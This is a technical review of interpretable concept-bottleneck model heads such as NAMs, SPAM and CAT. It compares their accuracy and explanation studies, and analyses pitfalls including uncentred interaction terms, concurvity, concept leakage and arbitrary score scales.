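Dubey and colleagues tested both versions on the bird concept scores that Radenovic and colleagues used, and on tables of raw features. In the table below, the bird columns give accuracy in per cent (higher is better), and the last column gives error on raw features (lower is better).

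| | CUB | iNaturalist Birds | California house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 74.51 | 39.32 | 0.735 |
| Curves (NAM) | 76.32 | 41.94 | 0.572 |
| Linear SPAM, order 2 | 77.86 | 46.05 | 0.647 |
| Neural SPAM, order 2 | 77.62 | 46.89 | 0.491 |
| Unrestricted network | 76.84 | 45.84 | 0.501 |

Dubey and colleagues conclude that the bird tasks do not need nonlinear curves once the model includes products. The CUB results support this, since the linear version was ahead by 0.24 points, or about 14 photographs out of 5,794. On iNaturalist Birds, the neural version was ahead by 0.84 points, or about 125 photographs out of 14,860, so curves may still help a little there. The linear version also has some curvature because of its square roots, so it is more accurate to say that *learned* curves add little once the model has rescaled products.

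Products helped more than curves on these concept scores. On iNaturalist Birds, adding curves to a linear head gained 2.6 points, while adding products gained 6.7. On house prices, however, curves reduced the error almost twice as much as products did. Results on tables of raw features, such as house prices, are therefore a poor guide to whether a concept bottleneck needs curves or products.

Third-order terms changed little on the bird datasets. They raised iNaturalist accuracy to 46.84% for the linear SPAM and 47.22% for the neural one, and slightly lowered both results on CUB. On Common Objects, a household-object dataset, the linear SPAM scored 23.61 at order 2 and 23.68 at order 3, compared with 23.76 for the unrestricted network. Higher-order interactions do matter in some tables of raw features. On the forest-type task, the neural SPAM's accuracy was 77.7% with pairs, 88.6% with triples,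 and 94.1% with triples and eight curves per feature, compared with 96.9% for the unrestricted network.

Low rank alone does not explain why SPAM does well. Dubey and colleagues also fitted a linear model with a separate weight for every pair, which reached 76.17% on CUB and 42.92% on iNaturalist Birds, less than the linear SPAM on both. But SPAM also differs from that model by taking square roots, sharing its weighted sums among species, and randomly switching off some of the squares during training. On house prices, 400 squares for eight features impose no limit on rank, yet SPAM still reduced the error from 0.729 to 0.647, so something other than rank must account for that gain.

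The CUB figures need extra caution. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* trained classifiers directly on the attributes that annotators had marked in each photograph, and the best one named the right species only 37.5% of the time. The annotations are noisy, so this is not an upper limit, but every head in the table is about twice as accurate, which suggests that the predicted scores contain much more information than the marked attributes. The audit advises against reading much into differences in CUB accuracy, and this applies to gaps of one or two points between heads.

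### Six per cent of the pairs

To find out how many pairs the bird model needs, Dubey and colleagues penalized the absolute size of every weight uki, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. A pair keeps a nonzero weight only if both of its concepts appear in the same weighted sum. A sum of ten concepts, for example, creates 45 pairs instead of 38,503.

With 800 squares on CUB, 6% of the possible pairs were enough for competitive accuracy, which suggests that most bird concepts do not interact in any important way. The model is still not readable as a whole, because 6% of 38,503 pairs is about 2,300, each with a different weight for every species. Kishimoto and colleagues' method gives more direct control over how much there is to read, because the designer fixes the number of pairs before training.

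Two later papers look for structure among interactions between raw features. *LIT-LVM* (2025) also assumes that the table of pair weights has a low-dimensional structure, and uses this to regularize linear models with interaction terms. *SCAN* (2026) searches for higher-order interactions without listing every candidate, and trains by ordinary gradient descent on batches of data.

*LIT-LVM* repeats the SPAM paper's conclusion that pairs are the "sweet spot" between flexibility and interpretability. The accuracy results partly support this, since triples added little on most datasets. The evidence about interpretability is weaker, because it comes from a study in which no participant saw an explanation with triples.

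### Guessing the model's answer

In that study, Dubey and colleagues asked people to guess what a model had predicted from an explanation of its prediction. They recruited 150 participants per experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant

1. saw eight bird photographs with explanations, four that the model had assigned to species A and four to species B;
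2. saw the explanations for five new photographs, but not the photographs themselves;
3. chose, for each explanation, whether the model had predicted A or B.

Participants could go back to the eight examples at any time. Each explanation listed the seven most important terms with their contributions, such as a wing colour with a positive number. For the linear SPAM, an average of 3.1 of the seven terms were pairs of concepts.

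The researchers compared SPAM with a linear head and with LIME, which explains an unrestricted network's prediction for one input by fitting a linear model to the network's behaviour near that input. Participants guessed correctly 71% of the time with SPAM, 67% with the linear head and 65% with LIME. Random guessing would give 50%.

The difference between SPAM and LIME is statistically significant, with a one-sided p-value of 0.0002. For SPAM and the linear head, the one-sided p-value is 0.038 and the two-sided value is about 0.076, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. That difference is also small, since participants averaged about 2.8 correct guesses per four photographs with SPAM's explanations and 2.7 with the linear head's.

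The scores cover four photographs because the researchers used the first guess to screen out everyone who got it wrong. This removes some inattentive participants, but half of those who guess at random will pass.

A pair names two concepts, so SPAM's lists contain more information than a linear list of the same length. To check whether this explained the result, Dubey and colleagues varied the number of terms for SPAM and LIME. Accuracy was highest at seven terms for both methods, so longer LIME lists did not make up the difference. They did not report the same test for the linear head, which would be a closer comparison.

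The task measures whether the listed terms differ between two predicted species in a way that people can learn from eight examples. This is a reasonable minimum for an explanation. If the lists did not reflect what drove the prediction, participants would do no better than chance.

But people can succeed without understanding the model. A participant who notices that species A's lists usually mention a white belly can match new lists to old ones. The same strategy would work if the concept names were wrong, or if the researchers consistently replaced them with code words. The choice of birds made matching easier, since hardly anyone would confuse a western gull with a purple finch or a Baltimore oriole with a Pacific loon, which were two of the five pairs.

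The study also did not ask participants to find a model's mistakes, predict how its answer would change if a concept score changed, or use the model to make a better decision. A person correcting a concept score needs to be able to predict how the answer will change. The SPAM and LIME explanations came from different models, so the gap between them may be partly due to the models.

The study's most important limitation for additive heads is that no participant saw a curve. It compared lists of numbers, so it provides no evidence about whether people can read shape functions or whether a product is easier to understand than a graph.

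### One score for each group of features

SPAM on bird photographs starts from annotated concepts. Duong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CAT*, wanted a polynomial head without the cost of annotation. In their concept-based Taylor additive model, or CAT, the user only sorts the raw features into groups and names each group. For a dataset of Airbnb listings, for example, the researchers sorted 126 features into six groups:

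| Group | Number of features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Amenities | 100 | wifi, kitchen, heating |
| Host | 7 | response time, length of time as a host |
| Listing | 3 | minimum and maximum nights |
| Reviews | 7 | overall rating, cleanliness |
| Property | 4 | room type, number of bedrooms |
| Location | 5 | city, latitude, longitude |

A small neural network turns each group into one number, and a polynomial combines the six numbers into a predicted price. All the parts train together, with the prices as the only labels.

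These numbers differ from the usual concept scores because nobody has defined what a high or low value means. The name "location" only describes which features go in. Training could reverse the sign of a score and adjust the polynomial to compensate without changing any prediction. A person also can't intervene on the score, because there is no true value to enter.

Grouping can also hide effects that a reader would want to see. Duong and colleagues put age, sex and race into one "demographic" group for the defendant records that ProPublica released. CAT feeds all three into one network, so a user can't find the effect of race in the head and set it to zero, as they could in a NAM.

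On the Airbnb data, CAT with an order-2 polynomial had an error of 0.549, compared with 0.668 for a NAM and 0.544 for an unrestricted network. The comparison with the NAM doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying concepts, because CAT's location network can also combine latitude and longitude freely before the polynomial. This lets it single out an expensive district, which a NAM can't do. When Duong and colleagues removed the group networks and gave the polynomial all the raw features, the error rose to 0.598.

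CAT stores its polynomial's weights in a form called a Tucker decomposition. SPAM multiplies each weighted sum of the inputs by itself, whereas CAT computes two sets of sums with different weights, multiplies every sum in one set by every sum in the other, and combines the products into the answer. With eight sums in each set, this gives 64 products.

The researchers adopted this form to save parameters, but with few concepts it uses more than the full polynomial would. For six scores and ten possible answers, the order-2 head has 880 parameters. The same polynomial written out in full has 280, because each answer needs 6 weights for single scores, 21 for squares and pairwise products, and one constant. CAT is small mainly because it has few groups, not because of the decomposition.

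### Different heads on the same factors

Duong and colleagues compare heads more fairly in their image experiments, which use disentangled representation learning. This method trains a network to describe images with a few numbers that vary as independently as possible. They extracted six such factors, such as style and shape, from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They extracted nine, such as skin tone and hair length, from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and used them to predict whether the person was labelled male or female. These are named latent factors rather than annotated concept scores, because no annotator had defined them in advance.

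The comparison is fair only if all the heads received the same factors, and the parameter counts indicate that they did. The NAM for MNIST has 40,326 parameters, the same number as the NAM for the defendant records, which have six features, so it must have taken six inputs, not the 784 pixels of a digit. The unrestricted network's score on MNIST is also far below what such networks achieve from pixels. On CelebA, the NAM's 67,210 parameters correspond to ten inputs, although the paper lists nine factors.

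The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. F1 combines the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| | MNIST (digits) | CelebA (portraits) |
|---|---|---|
| NAM | 0.8635 | 0.7226 |
| NBM | 0.8878 | 0.7231 |
| SPAM, order 2 | 0.9318 | 0.7129 |
| SPAM, order 3 | 0.9426 | 0.7385 |
| CAT, order 2 | 0.9469 | 0.7436 |
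| CAT, order 3 | 0.9517 | 0.7579 |
| Unrestricted network | 0.9510 | 0.7601 |

The gaps on MNIST look much smaller in the paper's accuracy figures, which are 97.2% for the NAM and 99.0% for order-3 CAT. These figures are consistent with an average over ten yes-or-no questions, one for each digit. If so, a 4 misread as a 9 makes only two of the ten answers wrong, and the reported error is a fifth of the real one. Correcting for this gives an ordinary accuracy of about 86% for the NAM and 95% for CAT, in line with their macro-F1.

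On the digits, the heads that multiply concepts closed nearly all of the gap between the curves and the unrestricted network. This makes sense because no single factor, such as slant or width, identifies a digit. On the portraits, an order-2 SPAM did slightly worse than a NAM, and the best polynomial gained only 3.5 points over the curves. Each figure is an average of three training runs, so the smaller differences between SPAM and CAT may be due to chance.

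The parameter count shows that this comparison uses the neural version of SPAM, which at order 2 has slightly more than twice as many parameters as the NAM. The only curves in CAT's head are the powers of each score, but it did at least as well as SPAM on both datasets. This agrees with the bird results, where adding learned curves to products helped little.

### A location curve with the wrong slope

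Duong and colleagues present the Airbnb model as an example of an explanation that people can follow. They publish the whole order-2 polynomial and plot a shape function for each of the six first-order terms. In the polynomial, the terms that involve the location score z6 are

1.73·z6 − 0.46·z6² + 2.15·z1·z6 − 1.08·z2·z6 − 1.2·z3·z6 + 1.07·z4·z6 + 2.28·z5·z6

where z1 to z5 are the scores for amenities, host, listing, reviews and property. The first-order term has a slope of +1.73, so a reader would conclude that a higher location score raises the price.

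To find the slope in the full model, one has to include the products. The plots show the range of each score. Amenities run from about −3.5 to −0.5, property from −2.0 to −0.25 and location from −0.8 to −0.2, so all three are always negative. At the midpoints of all six ranges, the slope for location is

1.73 + 0.46 − 4.30 − 0.54 − 0.18 + 0.24 − 2.57 = −5.2

The 0.46 comes from the squared term, and the −4.30 and −2.57 come from the products with amenities and property. So for a typical listing, a higher location score lowers the predicted price three times as steeply as the first-order term raises it. With the other scores at their midpoints, the slope returns to about zero only if amenities and property are both at the top of their ranges.

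The same calculation reverses the sign for every concept:

| | Midpoint of range | Slope of first-order term | Slope in full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amenities | −2.0 | +0.69 | −2.3 |
| Host | 0.5 | −0.46 | +1.8 |
| Listing | 0.15 | −0.44 | +2.7 |
| Reviews | 0.225 | +0.45 | −4.6 |
| Property | −1.125 | +0.96 | −3.3 |
| Location | −0.5 | +1.73 | −5.2 |

The model may be sensible. Its location network could be giving low scores to expensive districts, since nothing fixes the direction of the score. The error is in the plots, because the researchers did not purify the curves. A first-order term describes the effect of one score when all the others are zero, but no listing in the plotted ranges has scores of zero for amenities or property.

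Purification would move the missing effects out of the products. For example, if the average amenities score is −2.0, the product of amenities and location splits into

2.15·z1·z6 = 2.15·(z1 + 2.0)·z6 − 4.30·z6

The last term depends on location alone, so it belongs in the location curve. Moving the corresponding part of every product into that curve makes it fall throughout its plotted range. The exact amounts depend on the true averages and on how the scores are correlated.

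Duong and colleagues also use the same uncentred coefficients to rank the concepts by importance. Location and property rank highest, which they take as a sign that the model reasons about rent as people do. A rough alternative is to multiply each full-model slope by the width of its score's range, which puts amenities first, property second and location third. Expanding the polynomial around the average scores instead of zero would have made the first-order slopes describe a typical listing, without changing any predictions.

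## What a curve over a concept score shows, and what distorts it

CAT's location curve had the wrong slope because the head also multiplied location by other scores. A head made only of curves contains no products, so the other scores can't change what a concept adds to the sum. Radenovic and colleagues call the graphs of such a model an exact description of how it computes a prediction. LIME explains a network by approximating it, but an additive head needs no approximation because it computes its prediction from the sum of the curves' values.

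### Reading an intervention off a curve

With a logit link, changing the score of concept k from a to b changes the log-odds of the answer by

fk(b) − fk(a)

When only one concept's score changes, the other concepts' contributions stay the same, so they cancel out of the difference in the model's output. *Additive Logistic Models as Interpretable Likelihood-Ratio Scores for AUC-Based Classification* (2015) states this as a formal proposition. One graph therefore shows a concept's whole effect, whatever values the others take.

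In the invented bird example, the photograph scored 0.8 for a red breast, and the head with curves gave a sum of −1.5 and a probability of 0.18. Suppose a person sees that only a small patch is red and changes the score to 0.4. The curve for red is −1.4 at 0.8 and +1.2 at 0.4, so the sum rises by 2.6 to 1.1, and the probability rises to 0.75. Changing the score from 0.8 to 0.4 adds 2.6 to the sum for any photograph, which multiplies the odds by about 13, but the change in probability depends on the other scores. If the sum had started at −5, the probability would have risen only from 0.007 to 0.083.

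When a user corrects several concept scores, the sum changes by the total of the individual effects, regardless of the order of the corrections. A user with little time can therefore start with the concepts whose curves could change the sum the most.

This only works if a correction doesn't change the other scores, which isn't true of every concept bottleneck. In Park's model, confirming that a bird has a black crown also raises the probability that it has a black throat. Five corrections brought accuracy on CUB to 96.9%, compared with 76.8% for a model in which each correction changed only one concept. If a model like Park's had curves, the full effect of a correction would be the sum of the changes on all of them.

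The value that replaces a concept score also needs to be chosen carefully, because it can fall outside the range of scores used to fit the curve. If the encoder's scores for striped wings run from 0.03 to 0.94 on the training images, the data don't determine the curve's height at 1, and trees and splines extrapolate differently.

Koh and colleagues avoided the extremes by using the 5th and 95th percentiles of the training scores. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that this rule ignores how the scores are distributed. For example, if a concept is present in only 2% of images and the encoder ranks them well, the 95th percentile falls among images that lack the concept. The correction is then too small if the curve is a rising straight line, and it could even have the wrong sign if the curve rises and falls.

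One can also average the curve's height over the training images in which the concept is present, instead of choosing a single score. This average uses only scores that occur in the training data, and it resembles Almudévar and colleagues' definition of an intervention, which averages over the scores that go with the concept's true value.

All of these readings are facts about the model. The asthma term in the pneumonia study described the model exactly, but it would have been dangerous to use it to guide treatment. Zhang, Martinelli and John complain that papers often present fitted curves as if they showed how the real world works. Drawing conclusions about the world from a curve requires further assumptions, each of which can fail separately.

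### Equal accuracy, different curves

In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) used several algorithms to fit additive models to ten datasets of raw features. The best algorithms had nearly the same average accuracy but produced different curves.

On defendant records from Broward County, a spline model showed a strong effect of race. A best-first version of the EBM, which always grows its next tree on the most useful feature, showed almost none, although the two models had nearly equal AUCs (0.743 and 0.745, respectively). The ordinary EBM also showed an effect of race. The best-first algorithm had probably attributed the effect of race to stronger features correlated with race.

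Leaving out weak features can also harm small groups. On census data about income, the best-first model's loss was 5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other". A head that drops weak concepts could similarly fail on a rare species whose identification depends on one of them.

Chang and colleagues tested which algorithms recover the right curves. They kept the features of six real datasets but generated new labels from additive models whose curves they knew. They used five kinds of model to generate the labels, because an algorithm tends to do well on labels generated by its own kind of model. The last column below gives each algorithm's worst score across the five kinds, averaged over the datasets, where 100 is the best algorithm and 0 the worst.

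| | Average AUC, real labels | Match to known curves, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.866 | 38.1 |
| XGBoost, one input per tree | 0.866 | 52.2 |
| Splines | 0.865 | 35.1 |
| Fused lasso | 0.864 | 53.8 |
| Logistic regression | 0.853 | 20.3 |

(The fused lasso gives every observed value its own height and penalizes differences between neighbours, so its curves are flat with occasional jumps.)

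Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based models, but the case for the EBM in particular is weaker than its first place in their ranking suggests. They rank the algorithms on six properties and add up the ranks, lowest total first, which gives the EBM 12.5 and XGBoost 13. If the property of using many features is left out, XGBoost leads with 9, and the EBM's 11.5 is close to the fused lasso's 12.

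Tree curves can also contain false jumps. In the intensive-care data, the EBM's risk curve for blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attribute the dips to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those round numbers. But when they generated labels from a smooth spline model, the tree-based models' curves still had a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. The medical explanation may be right, but the curve alone doesn't establish it.

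Fitting several algorithms and comparing their curves is an easy check, particularly for a head on precomputed concept scores. A shape that appears only with trees or only with splines is suspect. Agreement is weaker evidence that a shape is real, as the bicycle data showed. The study also left out small datasets, where Chang and colleagues think a preference for smooth curves might help. CUB, with about 30 photographs per species, may be one of these datasets.

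### When two concepts rise and fall together

Suppose a concept list contains both "red breast" and "crimson breast", and the encoder gives them the same score on every image. Let g be the curve that correctly relates this score to the answer. Training can divide g between the two concepts in any way that adds up to g, for example:

| Curve for "red breast" | Curve for "crimson breast" | Effect of correcting "red breast" alone |
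|---|---|---|
| g | 0 | the full change in g |
| g/2 | g/2 | half the change |
| 3g | −2g | three times the change |

The three heads make identical predictions on every image. In the third, crimson appears to count against the species whenever red counts for it. The heads' predictions differ if a person corrects one score but not the other, so concurvity affects interventions as well as graphs. Each head's curves still describe its own response exactly, but the data gave no reason to prefer one response over another.

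A curve over one score can reproduce another score even when the two are uncorrelated. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) generated one input from a normal distribution and used its absolute value as the second. The two inputs are uncorrelated, but a V-shaped curve over the first reproduces the second exactly. When they trained a NAM to predict the second input, the two curves' outputs had a correlation of 0.92.

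Their remedy is a penalty on such correlations:

R = average over all pairs of |corr(fi(ci), fj(cj))|

Training minimises the prediction error plus the penalty λR. The correlations are estimated from the current batch, so larger batches give better estimates. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. In the example with the absolute value, the penalty reduced the correlation from 0.92 to −0.03.

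On the raw features of the California housing data, the penalty reduced R from about 0.2 to 0.05. It shrank the contributions of the number of households and the population, which were large without it and mostly cancelled each other. The curve for income, which is nearly uncorrelated with the other features, barely changed. Feature importance also varied less across 60 random starting points with the penalty.

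The test error rose from about 0.58 to 0.64. Siems and colleagues call this loss of accuracy insignificant, but it is more than a third of what Agarwal and colleagues' NAM had gained over linear regression on the same data. That is a lot to lose if the only purpose is to predict prices, though perhaps not if someone has to defend the curves.

The penalty does not establish which of two correlated inputs affects the outcome. Siems and colleagues found that a model trained on two identical inputs relied on one of them, and that the choice varied with the starting point. When the correlation was 0.9 and only the first input mattered, the model picked that input more often, but not always. On the housing data, it tended to choose between latitude and longitude in the same way.

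The effect can be divided in other ways even when the penalty equals zero. Suppose two identical scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let t be the score minus 1/2. If the correct effect is t + t², one curve can be t and the other t², because t and t² are uncorrelated. A reader would then see a straight line for one concept and a U-shaped curve for its duplicate. Zhang, Martinelli and John found a related problem in an experiment with two strongly correlated inputs. As they increased λ, the NAM's curves became less correlated but remained nonlinearly dependent. They suggest penalizing nonlinear dependence too. That would rule out the division into t and t², but which duplicate gets the whole effect would still be arbitrary.

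Another example has seven inputs, and the answer depends directly on inputs 1, 5 and 6. Input 5 is roughly the square of input 3, so a curve over input 3 can replace the curve over input 5. NAMs trained on the correct three inputs had an error of 0.528, and NAMs that used input 3 instead of input 5 had an error of 0.539. That gap is about one standard deviation between training runs, so a researcher could not tell from accuracy which explanation was right.

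A simpler remedy for duplicates is to merge them before training, or to plot the sum of their curves as both scores change together. This sum is g in every version of the model. Related concepts that are not duplicates are harder to handle, and concept lists contain many of them. The encoder can add to the problem by letting one concept's score carry information about another, so the scores can depend on each other more than the concepts do. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) defines a separate measure for this "interconcept leakage".

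### Several answers and one curve

In a multi-class head, as in a multi-class EBM, adding the same function h(ck) to every class's curve for concept k leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with six models, each with three classes and one feature. All the curves rise in one model, fall in another and oscillate in a third, but all six models give the same probabilities.

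Differentiating the logarithm of a class's probability shows which way it moves. For class A and concept k, the slope is

(slope of A's curve) − (average slope of all classes' curves, weighted by their probabilities)

Suppose the curves for species A, B and C have slopes of 3, 2 and 1. If their current probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the probability-weighted average slope is 2.5, so B becomes less likely as the score rises, even though its own curve goes up. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the average is 1.5 and B becomes more likely. With several classes, the direction of a concept's effect on one class can therefore depend on the other concepts. Whatever the other scores are, the log of the ratio between A's probability and B's changes by exactly the change in A's curve minus the change in B's.

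Zhang, Tan and colleagues propose a remedy called API, which chooses a function h for each feature after training. Each class's curve must rise where that class's probability rises on average, and fall where it falls. Among the functions that satisfy this, API picks the one that makes the curves smoothest. They prove that a solution always exists, and the predictions stay the same.

API was tested on records of nearly four million births in the United States, with one class for survival and eleven for causes of death. The usual display sets the curve for survival to zero and shows every other class relative to it. In that display, all eleven curves fell as birth weight rose to 3,000 grams, and a medical expert asked why the risk seemed to differ so little by cause. After API was applied, the curves showed that the smallest babies were less likely than others to die in accidents, and that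 deaths from congenital malformations peaked at a birth weight of 1,500 grams. Medical experts confirmed that these patterns agreed with what they knew.

The guarantee is about averages, so for an individual photograph a species' probability can move in the opposite direction to its curve. Linear heads have the same ambiguity. A positive weight for "red breast" doesn't mean a red breast makes the species more likely, because other species may have larger weights for it.

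### What else the score carries

A curve over the "striped wings" score describes the effect of that score, which may encode more than stripes. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the usual training objective permits this. The objective rewards a score for containing everything needed to predict its concept but does not penalize it for containing other information, so a score could encode the whole photograph and still meet the objective.

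Suppose the encoder gives striped wings a score of 0.91 on one species and 0.97 on another. Both scores correctly indicate that the concept is present, but a curve with a step between them can separate the two species. A straight line gives every difference of 0.06 the same effect, so flexible curves may be better at exploiting leakage. A sharp bend where the concept is clearly present is a reason to suspect leakage.

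To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues trained models on some properties of each image and withheld others. They measured what share of the uncertainty about the withheld properties was removed by the scores, beyond what the true concepts already revealed. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain pictures of simple objects with known properties, and AwA2 contains photographs of animals. The table covers withheld properties that help with the task, and all figures are percentages. The "strict" model is the strongest version of their remedy.

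| | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty removed, ordinary bottleneck | 28.1 | 18.1 | 18.5 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Uncertainty removed, strict | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Task accuracy, ordinary bottleneck | 99.9 | 100.0 | 73.8 | 77.6 | 91.1 |
| Task accuracy, strict | 24.9 | 30.1 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 88.7 |

On the first two datasets, most of the ordinary model's accuracy came from information outside its concepts. These are extreme cases, because the researchers chose concepts that are poor predictors of the answer. Leakage was much smaller by this measure on the photographs of birds and animals. The ordinary model's scores also contained information that was useless for the task. In Shapes3D, knowing the scores reduced uncertainty about the orientation by 20.6%.

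The remedy adds a third term to the training objective. This term pulls each score towards a target that depends only on the true concept, +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. A person who corrects a concept enters the target value instead of a percentile. On CIFAR-10 the remedy removed hardly any of the leakage, and Almudévar and colleagues concede that complete removal is difficult on varied images.

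This remedy limits an additive head, because a curve can do little more than a straight line when every score is close to one of two targets. Binary concepts, another remedy, have the same drawback, though they reduced accuracy only slightly in Park's experiments. On CUB, accuracy was 67.3% with binary concepts and 67.5% with graded scores, but on CIFAR-100 the gap was 1.3 points. Curves are most compatible with strict control of leakage when the annotations are graded, as radiologists' ratings are. The target for a continuous concept is three times its value, which preserves the differences that a curve needs.

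Binary scores have problems too. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* points out that the usual bird labels are identical for all photographs of a species. An encoder that recognises the species can therefore get every concept label right without detecting features such as wings. These labels agree with annotators' marks for individual photographs only 82% of the time, so a much higher concept accuracy suggests that the encoder is predicting what is typical of the species.

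The audit tested this by limiting how much of the photograph each score could depend on. When the encoder could use the whole image, a linear classifier on the scores identified the species correctly 72% of the time. Accuracy fell to 43% with patches of 33 by 33 pixels and to 16% with patches of 9 by 9. Rounding the scores made little difference, so most of this information was not in small differences between score values. Some of the drop reflects concepts that don't fit in a small patch, since concept accuracy also fell, from 96% with the whole image to 90% with the larger patches and 76% with the smaller ones. Training the 33-pixel version jointly with the task raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% and lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

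Small patches also show where a score comes from. When all photographs of a species shared the same labels, the highest-scoring patch was near the correct body part in 80% of cases for head concepts but only 18% for body concepts. The encoder often used the head to predict wing and tail concepts. When each photograph had its own labels, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts. A curve named "striped wings" could therefore accurately show the effect of a bird's face. The audit covered only one dataset and did not test interventions directly.

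*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) disputes the usual view of leakage. It argues that a model often needs some leakage to be accurate and respond well to corrections, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. It also argues that the evidence that leakage harms interpretability is often inconclusive. The argument about accuracy is sound, as the first two columns of the table show, but it does not make a curve's label correct. Almudévar and colleagues suggest a possible compromise for future work, which is to add an unnamed score that carries the useful information missing from the concepts. In an additive head, that score would have its own curve, and a reader could see how much it contributed to each prediction.

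### A score with no fixed scale

A curve's shape only means something if the horizontal axis does. Suppose an encoder and a head have been trained together, without concept labels. Take any strictly increasing function s, and make two changes:

- the encoder outputs s(c) wherever it used to output c;
- the head uses the curve f(s⁻¹(·)), which first undoes s and then applies f.

If an invertible function s rescales a concept score c to c′ = s(c), the curve f can be redrawn as f(s⁻¹(c′)). This equals f(c), so every prediction stays the same, but the curve's shape can change. For example, f(c) = 4√c rises quickly and then levels off. With s(c) = √c it becomes the straight line 4c′, and with s(c) = c^(1/4) it becomes 4c′², which starts flat and gets steeper. The same model can therefore show a saturating, proportional or accelerating effect, depending on how the concept is scored. A decreasing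 s would also reverse the curve's direction, which could happen with CAT's unlabelled concepts.

Training may still favour one of these versions, because a network can represent some functions more easily than others or because weight decay penalizes them differently. But that preference reflects the training procedure rather than the concept. The NAM's output penalty is the same for every version, because it depends only on the contributions, which are identical.

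A linear head allows less of this freedom to rescale the concept score, because only shifting the score or multiplying it by a constant keeps a straight line straight. Curves therefore make the scale less certain, and they are least needed when the model has a single output, since a flexible encoder could then output f(c) itself and leave the head linear. With several outputs, each with its own curve, one rescaling generally can't straighten them all. Comparisons between two classes' curves for the same concept, such as which stops rising first, then keep their meaning when the score is rescaled.

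Transforming the score by s also leaves each image's contribution unchanged, along with any importance measure based on contributions. It keeps the peaks and valleys in the same order, or reverses them, but can change the distances between them. One remedy is to plot the contribution against the score's percentile among the training images, which no increasing s can change. A flat right-hand end then means that the top 30% of images, say, receive almost the same contribution. A different collection of images would give a different plot.

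Labels fix the scale better, because training only on yes-or-no annotations pushes the encoder's output toward the correct probability, and training only on ratings pushes it toward the rating. Joint training weakens this effect when the weight on the concept error is small, since the encoder can then become less accurate on the concepts if that improves the final prediction. The head can't change the scale of CLIP similarities, but their units have no everyday meaning, so a threshold at 0.5 doesn't tell the reader how striped a wing is.

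### Do the critiques defeat the case for curves?

Zhang, Martinelli and John conclude that researchers should be more restrained in calling additive models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical use. They say one well-defined model may be enough to automate a decision predictably, but relying on one set of curves to learn about the data is risky. For that purpose, they recommend showing experts several models that predict about equally well.

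This seems right, but additive heads still have a substantial advantage. Correlated concepts and leakage affect unrestricted heads too, where they are harder to notice. An unrestricted head also has no single term for asthma that a doctor can find and delete.

Another challenge comes from complexity theory. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies how long a computer needs, in the worst case, to answer common questions about an additive model, such as how few inputs must change to reverse a yes-or-no answer. This question is easy if each input has a short list of possible values. The computer finds the change to each concept that moves the sum furthest in the desired direction, then makes the largest changes first until the sum crosses zero. In the bird example, the sum is −1.5 and changing the red breast score can add 2.6, so one change is enough.

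If the inputs are continuous, the question remains easy for splines but is NP-complete for NAMs and EBMs, so no known method is fast in every case. The hard part is finding the highest and lowest points of each curve. This matters little in practice for a concept head, because InterpretML already stores the EBM's curves as tables, and evaluating a NAM's curve at a thousand points gives an approximate answer at the precision of the plot.

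Other problems stay hard to compute even with short lists of values. One is deciding whether changing a given concept could change the yes-or-no answer for at least one input. Another is computing SHAP values for that answer, because they depend on how many combinations of the other scores put the sum just above or below the cut-off. SHAP values for the sum itself are easy to compute. If the inputs are independent, as Bassan and colleagues assume, a concept's SHAP value is the height of its curve minus the curve's average, which is what a centred plot shows. So some questions about a readable model may have no quick answer, but this does not affect the reading of a single intervention.

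Showing experts several models is the more practical difficulty. Five alternative heads would produce 50 graphs for the ten knee concepts, which a radiologist could look through in an afternoon, but 112,000 graphs for the 112 bird concepts, because each concept has a separate curve for each of 200 species.

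## What additivity costs when concepts interact

On the iNaturalist bird photographs, heads with one curve per concept performed worse than an unrestricted network until Radenovic and colleagues added terms for pairs of concepts. In simple cases, one can calculate exactly how much worse a head performs without these terms.

### The variance left behind

Let F(c) be the average answer for images with concept scores c. Functional ANOVA splits F into an additive part A (the constant and the curves) and an interaction part I (everything else). If the concepts are statistically independent, I is uncorrelated with every function of a single concept, and so with every sum of curves. For any additive head G, the average squared distance from F is therefore

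E[(F − G)²] = E[(A − G)²] + Var(I)

The best choice is G = A, which makes the first term zero and leaves Var(I). Under squared error, then, the best additive head loses exactly the variance held in the interactions. (The scatter of the answers around F adds the same amount to every head's error.)

The worst case is "exclusive or", a rule that gives 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present. If each concept is present half the time, independently of the other, the rule equals

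1/2 − 2(c1 − 1/2)(c2 − 1/2)

This is a constant plus a pure interaction. Learning only that the wings are striped, or only that the breast is red, leaves the answer at fifty-fifty. Both curves are therefore flat, and the head predicts 1/2 for every image, which is no better than chance. Adding a heatmap for the pair would fix this, but heatmaps miss three-way interactions in the same way. If the answer is 1 when an odd number of three such concepts are present, every curve and every heatmap is flat.

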